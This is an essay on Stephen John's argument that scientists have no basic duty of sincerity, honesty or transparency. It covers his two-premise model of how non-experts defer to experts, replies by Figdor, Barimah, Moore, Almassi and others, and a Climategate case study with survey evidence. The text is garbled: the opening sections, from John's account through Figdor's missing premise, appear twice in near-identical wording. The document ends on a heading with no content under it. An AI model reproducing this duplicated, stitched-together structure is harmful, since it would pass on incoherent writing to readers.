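# Stephen John's case against transparency and honesty norms in science communication

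## John's account of how non-experts learn, and the case against sincerity

The ethics of science communication concerns what scientists owe to the people they address, most of whom cannot check the science. The usual answer is that scientists should say what they believe, let outsiders see how they work, and admit what they do not know. In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) describes a near-consensus in democratic theory and the philosophy of science that experts should be honest, and quotes Keohane and colleagues, who call honesty "intrinsic to science".

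Stephen John, a Cambridge philosopher who works on public health and climate science, argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists are under no "basic obligation" to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. The paper dates from December 2017 and appears in the 2018 volume of the journal *Social Epistemology*. John calls the usual claims about these duties "analytically confused" and dangerous to both knowledge and politics. He begins with a theory of how non-experts learn from experts, uses it to argue against each supposed duty, and ends with a single rule of his own, a ban on "wishful speaking" (roughly, spreading poorly supported claims for the sake of something other than knowledge).

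John's test case is climate science, where the leading speaker is a corporate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC often reports that specialists agree on something. A listener still has to move from "specialists agree that the seas will rise" to "the seas will rise", and John's theory is an account of that step.

A basic duty binds for its own sake, whereas a derivative duty binds because keeping it usually serves some further purpose. John treats honesty as derivative, and the purpose he has in mind is modest. As the statistician Keith O'Rourke quotes him in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, he assumes only that the world is better if what true experts claim informs what everyone else believes. Honesty normally serves that purpose, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*,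 reports that John accepts honesty as the default. He can consistently do so while denying that any duty to be honest remains when honesty would leave people with worse beliefs.

John also separates three norms that are easily confused. Sincerity is a match between what a person asserts in public and what she privately believes. Transparency, or openness, means letting outsiders see how scientists arrive at their claims. Honesty, which John defines more narrowly than ordinary speech does, means reporting the limits of one's data and one's uncertainties, including doubts about how uncertain one is. A glaciologist who believes that an ice sheet is failing and says so is sincere. If she refuses to release her measurements, she is still sincere but not transparent, and if she gives her best guess at a date without the wide range around it, she is still sincere but not honest in John's sense.

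### The two premises

Suppose the IPCC announces a consensus on some claim, *p*. On John's account, a listener who ends up believing *p* has relied on two assumptions:

1. The IPCC reports that specialists agree on *p*.
2. Sociological premise: scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of why they assert *p* is that *p* met scientific standards for acceptance.
3. So *p* met those standards.
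4. Epistemological premise: if a claim meets scientific standards for acceptance, I should accept it too.
5. So I should accept *p*.

"Accept" here involves deference, or being willing to rely on someone else's grounds instead of one's own. John does not suppose that anyone consciously goes through these steps. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, a critical reply to the paper, describes the premises as implicit judgements, meaning that people who trust scientists behave as though they had made these judgements.

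The sociological premise is an inference to the best explanation of a claim's content. For example, the panel may have settled on its figure for sea-level rise, rather than one half the size, because the evidence supports it, or because the higher figure attracts grants, suits a government, or protects somebody's reputation. Someone who holds the premise thinks that the evidence explains the figure better than the alternatives do. The premise can be false of a real science, as in Figdor's example of the replication crisis in psychology, where common research practices advanced careers while making the published record less reliable.

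John separates the premises because people can accept one and reject the other. Climate sceptics typically agree that a claim which met scientific standards would deserve belief, but they reject the sociological premise because they think money or politics explains what climate scientists say. With astrology, the counterpart of the epistemological premise fails. A forecast may meet astrological standards, and the community of astrologers may apply those standards scrupulously, but most people in modern societies still have no reason to believe the forecast because they do not accept the standards as a guide to belief.

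If John is right about the sceptics, their dispute with climate science is largely about people and institutions. More evidence of warming will do little to persuade someone who thinks the institutions producing that evidence are corrupt.

### Why sincerity drops out

The model also implies that our entitlement to defer to scientists is what John, following the philosopher Philip Nickel, calls "norm-based" rather than "assurance-based". When a friend says that she locked the back door, her listener relies on her assurance. If she had no idea whether the door was locked, she has let him down even if it was. When a bank clerk reads out an account balance, the customer relies on the bank's rules and records, not on the clerk's private opinion about the balance.

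John thinks science is much more like the bank. In a phrase that O'Rourke quotes, the public trusts a "social type", the accredited scientist, because it assumes that institutions hold such people to proper standards. Neither of the two premises is about what any scientist believes.

John applies his account to a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a biology teacher with creationist convictions teaches her class the theory of evolution accurately and well without believing it. Lackey used the case to show that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who lacks it. John thinks the teacher also speaks properly, because what she tells the class meets scientific standards and she is speaking as a teacher of that subject. On his account, a panel member who has to present the panel's joint conclusion to the press is likewise right to assert it, even though she doesn't believe it.

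John's remaining case is the opposite. A scientist is convinced by new evidence that nobody has yet reviewed. She would be sincere in announcing the result, but John thinks she would also be acting improperly and taking a risk with other people's beliefs, because the claim has not yet met the standards her audience assumes it has met.

Of these cases, the one about unreviewed evidence shows only that sincerity is not enough to make scientific speech proper. It is not a counterexample to sincerity, if sincerity means asserting *only* what one believes, because a person can follow that rule by staying silent. The argument that sincerity is not *necessary* therefore rests on the cases of the teacher and the spokesperson.

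The spokesperson is the weaker of the two examples. If she says "the panel has concluded that the seas will rise by half a metre", she believes what she says, since the panel has concluded that. Figdor points out that reporters routinely do the same when they write that the IPCC said something and sincerely believe that it did. The spokesperson is insincere only if she drops the attribution and states the conclusion flatly. Lepoutre describes a practice that looks similar but is harder to defend, in which a panel member whose estimate lies far from the rest lets the majority figure stand as the group's position. Nobody on such a panel need assert that everyone agrees, but Lepoutre thinks the practice is plausibly designed to suggest more agreement than exists. If so, the audience is mistaken about the consensus itself, which is what John's listener reasons from.

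The teacher is a better case, because she makes flat assertions. A defender of sincerity could still reply that a basic duty can be outweighed without ceasing to be basic. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital does the right thing, but she still owes her friend an apology. Perhaps the teacher does her pupils a small wrong, which the value of teaching them evolution outweighs. John's case depends on her doing them no wrong at all, and here he seems to be right. It is hard to say what she would apologise for. If the pupils later discovered her private views, they might be startled, but they would have no reason to revise anything they had learned.

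### Figdor's missing premise

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa who approaches the paper from science journalism, thinks the two-step inference is missing a premise. The IPCC competes with universities, companies, campaign groups, Fox News and Facebook for listeners' belief, and on her account listeners defer to whichever source they rank highest. The inference therefore needs a "priority premise" that the listener should rank scientific institutions and their standards above the competition. John does remark that people in modern societies typically assume that scientific standards should govern their beliefs. Figdor replies that the inference needs this assumption, which depends on a social standing that science happened to have in the mid-twentieth century and has since partly lost.

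John has a fair answer to about half of this. The ranking of *standards* is arguably already part of the epistemological premise, since a person who puts scripture above evidence rejects that premise. Figdor allows that the amendment could go there. The ranking of *institutions* is a harder problem for John. Figdor has in mind people who accept scientific standards for, say, meteorology but prefer some other institution to the IPCC. John could reply that his premises describe what would justify acceptance, and that anyone who grants both premises but follows a television channel instead is making a mistake, even if a common one.

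That reply seems right as epistemology, but it is awkward for John in particular. His case against honesty appeals to what audiences will actually accept, so he can hardly dismiss the causes of their acceptance as irrelevant. His argument about sincerity is less vulnerable because it concerns what makes an assertion proper, which does not depend on how many rivals the speaker has.

Figdor also interprets the creationist teacher differently. She argues that the teacher rejects the priority premise for science, sees that her own religious institution is not dominant in her society, and acts as a mouthpiece for the institutions that are. In Figdor's view, the teacher is insincere in choosing to play that role at all. Figdor compares her to a journalist under an authoritarian government who passes on propaganda to keep a job, and concludes that sincerity remains a virtue wherever people can say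 what they think without fear of reprisal.

I find this comparison more helpful to John than to Figdor.

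## John's account of how non-experts learn, and the case against sincerity

The ethics of science communication concerns what scientists owe their audiences, most of whom cannot check the science for themselves. The usual answer is that scientists should say what they believe, let outsiders see how they work, and admit what they do not know. In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) describes a near-consensus in democratic theory and the philosophy of science that experts should be honest, and quotes Keohane and colleagues, who call honesty "intrinsic to science".

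Stephen John, a Cambridge philosopher who works on public health and climate science, argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists are under no "basic obligation" to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. The paper dates from December 2017 and belongs to the 2018 volume of the journal *Social Epistemology*. John calls the usual claims about these duties "analytically confused" and dangerous to both knowledge and politics. He begins with a theory of how non-experts learn from experts, uses it to argue against each supposed duty, and ends with a single rule of his own, a ban on "wishful speaking" (roughly, spreading poorly supported claims for the sake of something other than knowledge).

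John's test case is climate science, where the leading speaker is a corporate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC often reports that specialists agree on something, which is a fact about the specialists. His theory is an account of how a listener gets from "they agree that the seas will rise" to "the seas will rise".

A basic duty binds for its own sake, whereas a derivative duty binds because keeping it usually serves some further purpose. John treats honesty as derivative, and the purpose he has in mind is modest. The statistician Keith O'Rourke, in a January 2018 blog post, *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn*, quotes him as assuming only that the world is better if what true experts claim informs what everyone else believes. Honesty will normally help with that, and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues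 in Science Communication*, reports that John accepts honesty as the default. He can consistently accept this while holding that the duty no longer applies at all when keeping it would leave people with worse beliefs.

John also separates three norms that are easy to confuse. A person is sincere when what she asserts in public matches what she privately believes. Transparency, or openness, means letting outsiders see how scientists arrive at their claims. John uses honesty in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does, to mean that a scientist reports the limits of her data and her uncertainties, including doubts about how uncertain she is. For example, a glaciologist who believes that an ice sheet is failing and says so is sincere. She is still sincere if she refuses to release her measurements, which makes her not transparent, or if she gives her best guess at a date without the wide range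 around it, which makes her not honest in John's sense.

### The two premises

Suppose the IPCC announces a consensus on some claim, *p*. On John's account, a listener can get from the announcement to a belief in *p* as follows:

1. The IPCC reports that specialists agree on *p*.
2. Sociological premise: scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of why they assert *p* is that *p* met scientific standards for acceptance.
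3. So *p* met those standards.
4. Epistemological premise: if a claim meets scientific standards for acceptance, I should accept it too.
5. So I should accept *p*.

"Accept" here involves deference, a willingness to rely on someone else's grounds in place of one's own. John does not suppose that anybody consciously goes through these steps. In *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, a critical reply to the paper, Moore (2018) describes the premises as implicit judgements, in that people who trust scientists behave as though they had made them.

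The sociological premise is an inference to the best explanation of a claim's content. The panel may have settled on its figure for sea-level rise, rather than one half the size, because the evidence supports it, or because the higher figure attracts grants, suits a government, or protects somebody's reputation. Someone who holds the premise thinks the evidence explains the figure better than the alternatives do. This can be false of a real science. Figdor's example is the replication crisis in psychology, where common research practices advanced careers while making the published record less reliable.

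John separates the premises because people can reject one and accept the other. Climate sceptics typically agree that a claim which met scientific standards would deserve belief, but they reject the sociological premise because they think money or politics explains what climate scientists say. Most people in modern societies reject the astrological counterpart of the epistemological premise. An astrologer's forecast may meet the standards of astrology, and the community of astrologers may apply those standards scrupulously, but most people do not accept the standards as a guide to belief and so see no reason to believe the forecast.

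If John is right about the sceptics, their dispute with climate science is largely about people and institutions. More evidence of warming will do little to persuade someone who thinks the institutions producing the evidence are corrupt.

### Why sincerity drops out

The model also implies a view about trust. Following the philosopher Philip Nickel, John calls our entitlement to defer to scientists "norm-based" rather than "assurance-based". When a friend says that she locked the back door, her listener relies on her assurance. If she had no idea whether she locked it, she has let him down even if the door was locked. When a bank clerk reads out an account balance, the customer relies on the bank's rules and records, not on the clerk's own opinion about the balance.

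John thinks that science is much more like the bank. On his account, the public trusts the accredited scientist as a "social type", a phrase O'Rourke quotes, because it assumes that institutions hold such people to proper standards. Neither premise is about what an individual scientist believes.

In a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a biology teacher with creationist convictions teaches her class the theory of evolution accurately and well, without believing it. Lackey used the case to show that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who lacks it. John asks instead whether the teacher speaks properly. He thinks she does, because what she tells the class meets scientific standards and she is speaking as a teacher of that subject. He thinks the same of a panel member who has to present the panel's joint conclusion to the press even though she disagrees with it.

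In John's remaining case, by contrast, a scientist is convinced by new evidence that nobody has yet reviewed. She would be sincere in announcing the result, but John thinks she would be acting improperly and taking a risk with other people's beliefs, because the claim has not yet met the standards her audience assumes it has met.

The case of the unreviewed evidence shows that sincerity is not enough to make scientific speech proper. It does not show that sincerity is unnecessary, if sincerity means asserting *only* what one believes, because a person can follow that rule by staying silent. The argument that sincerity is not *necessary* therefore rests on the cases of the teacher and the spokesperson.

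The spokesperson is the weaker example. If she says "the panel has concluded that the seas will rise by half a metre", she believes what she says, because the panel did conclude that. Figdor points out that reporters routinely do the same when they sincerely report what the IPCC said. The spokesperson would be insincere only if she stated, without attribution, a conclusion she did not believe. A similar practice is harder to defend. Lepoutre describes panels on which a member whose estimate lies far from the rest lets the majority figure stand as the group's position. Nobody on such a panel has to assert that everyone agrees, but Lepoutre thinks the practice is plausibly designed to suggest more agreement than exists. In that case, the audience is mistaken about the consensus itself, which is what John's listener reasons from.

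The teacher is a better case, because she makes flat assertions. But a defender of sincerity can still reply that basic duties can give way to weightier ones without ceasing to be basic. Someone who breaks a lunch date to drive a neighbour to hospital has done the right thing, yet she still owes her friend an apology. Perhaps the teacher also does her pupils a small wrong, which the value of teaching them evolution outweighs. John's argument requires that she does them no wrong at all, and he seems to be right about this. It is hard to say what she would apologise for. If the pupils later discovered her private views, they might be startled, but they would have no reason to revise anything they had learned.

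### Figdor's missing premise

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa who approaches the paper from science journalism, thinks the inference is missing a premise. The IPCC competes for listeners' belief with universities, companies, campaign groups, Fox News and Facebook, and on her account listeners defer to whichever source they rank highest. The inference therefore needs a "priority premise" that I should rank scientific institutions and their standards above the competition. John does remark that people in modern societies typically assume that scientific standards should govern their beliefs. Figdor replies that the inference fails without this assumption, and that the assumption reflects a social standing that science had in the mid-twentieth century and has since partly lost.

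John has a fair answer to about half of this. His epistemological premise arguably covers the ranking of *standards* already, since a person who puts scripture above evidence rejects that premise, and Figdor allows that the amendment could go there. The ranking of *institutions* is harder for him to answer. Figdor has in mind people who accept scientific standards for, say, meteorology but prefer some other institution to the IPCC. John could reply that his premises describe what would justify acceptance, and that anyone who accepts both but follows a television channel instead is making a mistake, however common.

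That reply seems right as epistemology, but it is awkward for John. His case against honesty appeals to what audiences will in fact accept, so he can hardly call the actual causes of that acceptance irrelevant. His argument about sincerity is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns what makes an assertion proper, which does not depend on how many rivals the speaker has.

Figdor also reinterprets the example of the creationist teacher. In her view, the teacher rejects the priority premise for science, sees that her religious institution is not dominant in her society, and acts as a mouthpiece for the institutions that are. The teacher is insincere in choosing to play this role at all. Figdor compares her to a journalist under an authoritarian government who passes on propaganda to keep a job, and concludes that sincerity remains a virtue wherever people can say what they think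 without fear of reprisal.

The comparison supports John's position more than Figdor's. The teacher and the journalist are equally insincere, yet the teacher's audience comes away better informed and the journalist's probably does not. The two cases differ in whether the claims met proper standards, which is John's criterion. The reading also does not apply to the dissenting spokesperson, who may be under no threat and may think the panel's procedures excellent, but who lost the argument. Figdor's account of sincerity for journalists in a free society is a norm of asserting what "satisfies institutional epistemic standards", such as proper sourcing, which is very nearly the norm John wants to replace sincerity with. She adds that a reporter who followed every rule and then asserted something she had come to disbelieve would be acting perversely. John can agree and explain the perversity by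 the rules of journalism.

### Experts who invite trust

George Kwasi Barimah, of Leibniz University Hannover, rejects the bank-clerk picture altogether. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, argues that a scientist who goes on the radio to inform or advise the public is inviting trust. Listeners who accept make themselves vulnerable to her, and she takes on moral duties towards them. Barimah uses the philosopher Paul Faulkner's definition of "affective trust", in which I trust you to do something when I knowingly depend on you to do it and expect your awareness of my dependence to move you to do it. The evidence for this sort of trust is how people react when experts let them down. Patients resent a doctor who shows no interest in getting the diagnosis right, and during the COVID-19 pandemic people blamed experts whose public claims proved unreliable. Barimah concludes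 that experts who invite trust owe their audiences sincerity, honesty and transparency. A scientist who never addresses the public has not invited its trust and does not owe it these things in the same way.

John can accept that trust in experts has a moral side. His own ban on wishful speaking has a moral basis, since the practice, in words that Figdor quotes, "disrespects audiences by treating their beliefs as mere means". The disagreement is about which duties experts take on when they invite trust. In the pandemic example, people blamed the experts for being unreliable, which is separate from whether the experts believed what they said. Lackey's teacher can likewise take her pupils' dependence on her seriously and honour it by teaching them evolution, which she privately rejects. An invitation to trust plausibly creates a duty to be reliable and to care about the listener, but it takes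 a further argument to show that it also creates a duty to be sincere.

Barimah is more convincing about conversations between two people, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis or a researcher explaining the risks of a trial to a volunteer. A patient who asks "what would you do?" wants the doctor's own judgement, so a doctor who gives an answer she doesn't believe wrongs the patient, even if the answer matches the guidelines. Barimah accepts that the relationship is weaker when an expert addresses a mass audience. The two accounts may therefore fit different situations, and John's test case, climate science, is one where personal assurance counts for least. But both situations can arise in a single interview, as when a presenter asks a scientist what a report found and then asks whether she is worried herself.

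### Settled findings and work in progress

O'Rourke applies the model to statisticians and finds that it fits badly. In his view, the methods statisticians recommend are largely idiosyncratic, and accreditation is too new to guarantee much. He recalls that researchers at one university often told him a more senior statistician had approved their use of stepwise regression, an automatic method for choosing the variables in an analysis. That statistician had also dismissed his worries about confounding, in which outside factors distort an apparent effect. The papers were already with journals. Like the listener in John's model, the researchers had deferred to the accredited type of expert.

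John can say that the sociological premise was false in that case, so the deference was unwarranted. He would be right, but that would not have helped the researcher, who could not have known the premise was false.

O'Rourke also objects that John's model doesn't fit what collaborators need to learn. Open-ended research often has no consensus to report. The researcher has to grasp the statistical reasoning, the statistician has to grasp the researcher's field, and each has to keep checking that the other has understood. O'Rourke allows that the model suits the "static claims" that scientists make once they have reached a consensus. Moore similarly argues that John treats expert knowledge as a finished product. Moore's counterexample is the AIDS activists who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and whose criticism could improve both the science and public confidence in it.

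The natural reply is that John's claim covers only publics who receive results, not research partners. But much of what the public hears falls between these two cases. Figdor observes that journalists covering COVID-19 were reporting a consensus-to-date that kept changing, whereas climate science is static by comparison. Where standards and findings are still changing, the institution can vouch for less, and the expert's own opinion makes up more of the available evidence. A statistician who tells a client something other than what she thinks may be withholding the most useful thing she knows. John could accept this without calling sincerity basic, since it matters here only because it helps the client reach a true belief. Even so, scientists can safely leave out their own opinions in fewer cases than the example of the IPCC would suggest.

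## The Climategate emails and the case against transparency

In November 2009, a large cache of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia appeared online without the university's permission. The unit had around 16 staff, according to *The Fake Scandal of Climategate* (Wight 2010), but was well known for its record of measured temperatures going back to 1850. A major international climate summit was weeks away. Critics said the emails exposed a worldwide conspiracy, and the affair became known as Climategate. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce 2020) reports that some of the scientists suffered sustained abuse and death threats.

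John uses Climategate to argue that openness about science can do harm. In his view, the public saw ordinary scientists at work, mistook this for corruption, and withdrew trust that the scientists deserved.

### The emails and the inquiries

In the most famous email, which Moore quotes, unit director Phil Jones wrote in 1999 that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick" of adding "the real temps" to several data series, in one case to "hide the decline". Jones was adding measured temperatures to a graph, which would have shown any fall in them. So a blogger quoted in Hot Topic's *Analysis of stolen CRU emails by NZ blogger shows tawdry manipulation* was wrong to think the scientists were concealing a fall in global temperatures since 1998.

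The decline was in tree-ring data. Thermometer records do not go back a thousand years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from indirect evidence such as tree rings. One tree-ring series, compiled by Jones's colleague Keith Briffa, follows thermometer readings until about 1960 and then drops while the thermometers show warming. Researchers had already discussed this mismatch in print. "Mike" was Michael Mann, who had plotted thermometer readings alongside estimates from indirect evidence in the journal *Nature*, and "trick" meant a neat technique. For the cover graph of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones cut off the tree-ring data where they stopped tracking temperature and continued the line with thermometer readings.

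Moore counts eight investigations, one of them by a House of Commons committee, and says that on closer inspection the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. The university's independent review, chaired by Muir Russell, upheld the scientists' honesty in July 2010 but judged the cover graph misleading because it wasn't labelled to show that Jones had joined two kinds of data.

Other emails look bad for a different reason. Jones refused to give data to a critic whose aim, he wrote, was to find something wrong with it. He told a colleague that he had probably found a way around some freedom of information requests. He also promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to redefine the peer-reviewed literature. The 2007 report still cited the one he had called "garbage". But the Russell review found a consistent failure to be properly open, and Britain's information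 regulator found that the university had mishandled a request for information.

### John's argument

A listener who relies on the sociological premise (that scientific institutions work well enough for their claims to have met scientific standards) needs some idea of what a well-run institution looks like. John thinks most people get theirs from a "folk philosophy of science", an idealised and often false picture of good research in which, for example, scientists constantly debate everything and are never dogmatic. Real science benefits from some dogmatism, because a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before there is enough evidence for it. Someone who holds the folk picture and sees a scientist cling to a theory will conclude that the institution has failed, and may then reject claims that met every proper standard.

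Whether this matters depends on the kind of trust at stake. Trust is warranted when its object deserves it, and robust when it is hard to dislodge. Trust can have one quality without the other. Suppose a woman trusts climate scientists because she thinks they never quarrel. Her trust is warranted if the scientists are reliable, but one leaked quarrel could end it. John worries about trust like hers. Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, quotes his comparison: "publicising the inner workings of sausage factories does not necessarily promote sausage sales".

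John accepts that openness might eventually teach people how science works and make their trust more robust. But he answers, as Figdor reports, that it can do great harm in the short term. Climate sceptics can use the folk picture of science to block action on warming while the public is still learning, and the later gains may not make up for the delay. He concludes that transparency is not a basic duty and that scientists need to be open only when openness helps people believe what is true.

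The argument shows that openness can do harm, but a duty can be basic and still be outweighed, as with sincerity. Someone who thinks the public has a right to see how publicly funded scientists work could accept everything John says about fragile trust and still hold that openness is a basic duty. To conclude that it is not, John needs his further assumption that the point of science communication is to spread true belief, and Climategate cannot show whether that assumption is right.

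Moore adds an argument for opacity that does not depend on public misunderstanding. He cites the economist Andrea Prat, who compares two ways investors can monitor fund managers: looking at their yearly returns or asking them to explain their strategy. Prat argues that asking for explanations produces worse results, because managers then do what looks sensible to the client instead of what they think will work. Scientists who knew that outsiders would read every email might likewise become more cautious in their work as well as in their writing. Moore points out that the comparison is of limited use here, because investors can wait for the returns, but a government that waits to see whether the seas rise has lost its chance to act on the forecast.

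### Were the scientists open in the first place?

Barimah objects that Climategate is a poor example of transparency doing harm, because the scientists had not been transparent and somebody else released their emails. He argues that if the unit had published its work from the start and explained how it weighed the evidence, there would have been no damage to control. The Institute of Physics drew a similar lesson at the time. It told one of the inquiries that it wanted more transparency and was concerned about public confidence in science, according to *A mistaken message from IoP* (rasmus, 2010), a post on a blog run by climate scientists.

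Barimah is right about the emails on data and information requests. They were bad, and people could see that without holding a false philosophy of science. Nobody would have had a reason to write them if the data had been public. He is also partly right about the "trick", since a caption explaining the graph would have left little to expose.

But openness of this kind would not have covered the emails. No reasonable policy requires scientists to publish their private correspondence, and the shorthand they use with colleagues will always sound suspicious to some readers. The objection therefore doesn't refute John's claim that outsiders misread such material. Nor does it refute his claim that transparency is a derivative duty, because he can say that the unit should have published the data to promote true beliefs. But Climategate doesn't support his case against transparency, since most of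 the avoidable damage in 2009 came from too little openness. Moore reports that John himself concedes that concealment can backfire when scientists seem to have dodged scrutiny.

### Trust proxies

Moore mainly objects that John imagines each member of the public judging scientists alone. In practice, people rely on what Moore, following Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, calls "trust proxies", which scrutinise experts on behalf of those who lack the time or knowledge. A proxy can be a parliamentary committee, a newspaper, a social movement, or a randomly chosen group of citizens who spend weeks on one question. In Moore's AIDS example, the campaign group ACT UP was a proxy for many people affected by the disease, whose interests were closer to the group's than to the researchers'.

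On this view, the trouble in 2009 was that outsiders read the scientists' emails with nobody to explain them, and proxies then did the explaining. Moore thinks distrust was useful here because it prompts scrutiny, which leads to safeguards that make experts behave better. Consistent with this, the unit released almost all of its weather-station data in 2011, after a ruling by the information regulator. Less official critics can have a similar effect. Making Science Public (2016), a blog on science and politics, cites work by the sociologist Stephen Turner on online commenters who provided a check on medical experts' inflated claims about the removal of ovaries.

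This is a good answer to John's worry about unmediated exposure, but it also partly supports his case. Only a proxy needs access to the documents, so Moore's argument supports opening them to people competent to scrutinise them more than opening them to everyone.

But people choose their own proxies. openDemocracy's *two faces of denial* describes two conspiracy theories that grew out of the leak, one in which climate change is a hoax and another in which the leak was a plot against climate science. Someone who takes her cues from a person who believes the hoax theory will probably see all eight investigations as cover-ups. Wight was still arguing against charges of fraud in November 2010, after the main British inquiries had reported.

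### Competition for trust

Figdor thinks John has misdiagnosed why trust in science is fragile. People who find sausage-making disgusting will still eat sausages if the alternative is starvation, so their choice depends on what other food they have. In her view, science now has so many rivals for public belief that a listener who dislikes what she sees of climate science can easily turn to one of them instead. Figdor therefore adds a "priority premise" to John's inference.

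If that is the problem, Figdor argues, openness is part of the solution, because it treats the public with respect and so helps to win back deference. Her examples include psychologists who responded to failed replications by publishing more about their methods, and *The New York Times*, which now explains why it has left a source unnamed and how it verifies reports from the war in Ukraine. She also mentions the BBC's 1969 film about the royal family at home. Some feared it would destroy the monarchy's mystique, but she says it restored public support.

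The two diagnoses are compatible. People can turn to a rival source, and that source can use the folk philosophy of science to persuade them to stop trusting scientists. In *Understanding and Trusting Science*, Slater, Huxster and Bresticker report that cultural values predict trust in scientists better than scientific literacy does on politically entangled issues, which favours Figdor's diagnosis. But they also argue that schools and communicators should teach science as a process, whereas scientific literacy is usually understood as knowledge of particular facts. Teaching the process would be the remedy for the problem John identifies.

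Figdor's remedy is less well supported than her diagnosis. She admits that transparency may not lead to acceptance, and newspapers became more open during the same years that competition intensified, so we can't conclude from their example that openness won readers back. John could also point out that when a scientist discloses a weakness, she gives less scrupulous competitors material to use against her.

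### Exposure and explanation

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transparency", which covers several practices. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, separates three:

- Mere transparency means making information available, whether or not anyone can understand it. Britain's government did this when it released the membership and minutes of its scientific advisory group during the COVID-19 pandemic.
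- Publicity means communicating the information so that a particular audience can follow it and judge how well supported it is.
- Accountability means that the audience can answer back, by criticising the expert or imposing some sanction, and that the expert has to take this into account.

Metzen argues that transparency and publicity can each backfire in their own way. The Climategate leak was an extreme case of mere transparency, with thousands of documents and no guide to them. John's argument about the folk philosophy of science works best against this kind of exposure. It is weaker against publicity, because an expert who explains why the tree-ring data stop in 1960 is also correcting the audience's picture of science. Moore notes that John's own account of the emails is convincing, and John wrote it for people who were not climate scientists. According to an essay for BBC News (2009)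 published during the affair, the public may not follow radiation physics, "but they can follow an argument". However, explanation takes time, and an audience with no interest in the subject will not sit through it.

Ben Almassi, a philosopher at Governors State University, agrees with John that transparency should not be a general norm and would replace it with a duty to interpret. The metaphor of transparency suggests a pane of glass, where the expert stands aside so that others can see in. Almassi thinks this asks too little of experts, because outsiders still have to make sense of what they see. What a doctor should disclose also depends on the patient. Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted research linked a vaccine to autism, still has followers among parents. A doctor who raises his claims with a parent who isn't worried wastes the appointment and may lend him credibility, but refusing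 to discuss them with a frightened parent does nothing to ease the fear.

Almassi distinguishes discretion from manipulation with a test adapted from the philosopher Annette Baier. Experts should ask whether they are relying on people's continued ignorance of something to keep their trust. A spokesperson who is relieved that nobody asks an awkward question fails the test, even if they would have answered it truthfully.

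Baier's test is a problem for John, although Almassi presents the two as allies. The fragile trust that John wants to protect lasts only while the public does not see how scientists work, and that kind of dependence fails the test. John's best defence is that full knowledge would not destroy this trust. A listener who saw the emails and also understood science would still believe the climate scientists, so the threat to her trust is partial knowledge. This seems right about the tree rings. But a fully informed listener would also know that scientists had kept things from her because they expected her to misunderstand, and many people would trust them less for that alone.

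In a 2024 paper, Kristen Intemann, another philosopher, proposes a compromise on openness about the value judgements in research. A toxicologist, for instance, has to decide whether it is worse to approve a harmful chemical or to ban a safe one, and this affects how much evidence she demands. Intemann argues that experts should disclose such judgements when the judgements could reasonably affect what the audience decides, but need not list every choice they made. She adds that disclosure has to come with efforts to correct false beliefs about science, including the belief that good science is free of values.

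Intemann objects that people who withdraw trust because of a false belief are making a mistake, so John's argument shows at most that transparency can undermine trust, not *warranted* trust. This objection uses a different definition of warranted trust from John's. Intemann calls trust warranted when the person has good reasons for it, and someone who trusts scientists because she thinks they have no values lacks good reasons. John is concerned with trust in scientists who deserve it, and people can lose that trust through a mistake as easily as through good reasoning.

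She is more persuasive about the long-term effects of concealment. As Almassi quotes her, obscuring values "risks reinforcing false beliefs about how science works". As long as scientists accommodate the folk picture of science, the public remains as easy to shock as before, so the short-term harm that John cites never goes away. He needs to explain when educating the public is supposed to start.

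### What disclosure does to trust

John's argument depends on predicting how people will react, and experts have predicted such reactions badly before. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of the doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. One reason was that they feared patients might kill themselves, but they had no good evidence for this.

People who study trust in science disagree about how openness affects it. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) contends that institutions which limit transparency to preserve trust often lose it. *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so an institution that wanted only to be trusted would do best to lie about bad news. The paper calls this a problem, traces it, much as John does, to a public that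 thinks science is infallible, and proposes education as the solution.

Bad news should sometimes lower trust, though, as when a laboratory reveals that it has faked its results. John's argument concerns only disclosures of conduct that looks bad to the public but isn't.

Value judgements are a good test of John's forecast, because many people think scientists should not make them. Kevin Elliott and colleagues published two online experiments in 2017 in which participants read about a fictional scientist discussing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist assessed the health evidence in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other. Both experiments varied whether the scientist stated any values and whether the conclusion fitted them. Stating values tended to reduce the scientist's credibility, mostly among readers who did not share them. In 2022, Daniel Hicks and Emilio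 Lobato repeated the assessment experiment with about a thousand Americans and did not find that disclosure made the scientist less credible, even to readers with different values. The evidence for John's forecast is therefore weak on this point. Both studies also used a short statement from one fictional scientist, which is very different from a cache of private emails in the hands of hostile commentators.

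Evidence from Climategate itself is closer to John's case. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and concluded that the affair had reduced trust in climate scientists, but mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. If the folk philosophy of science fully explained the loss, trust should have fallen more widely, since liberals presumably have an idealised picture of science too. The pattern fits Figdor's account better, because the people whose trust fell were largely those who already had a reason to prefer another source.

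## The exaggerating shepherd and the case against honesty about uncertainty

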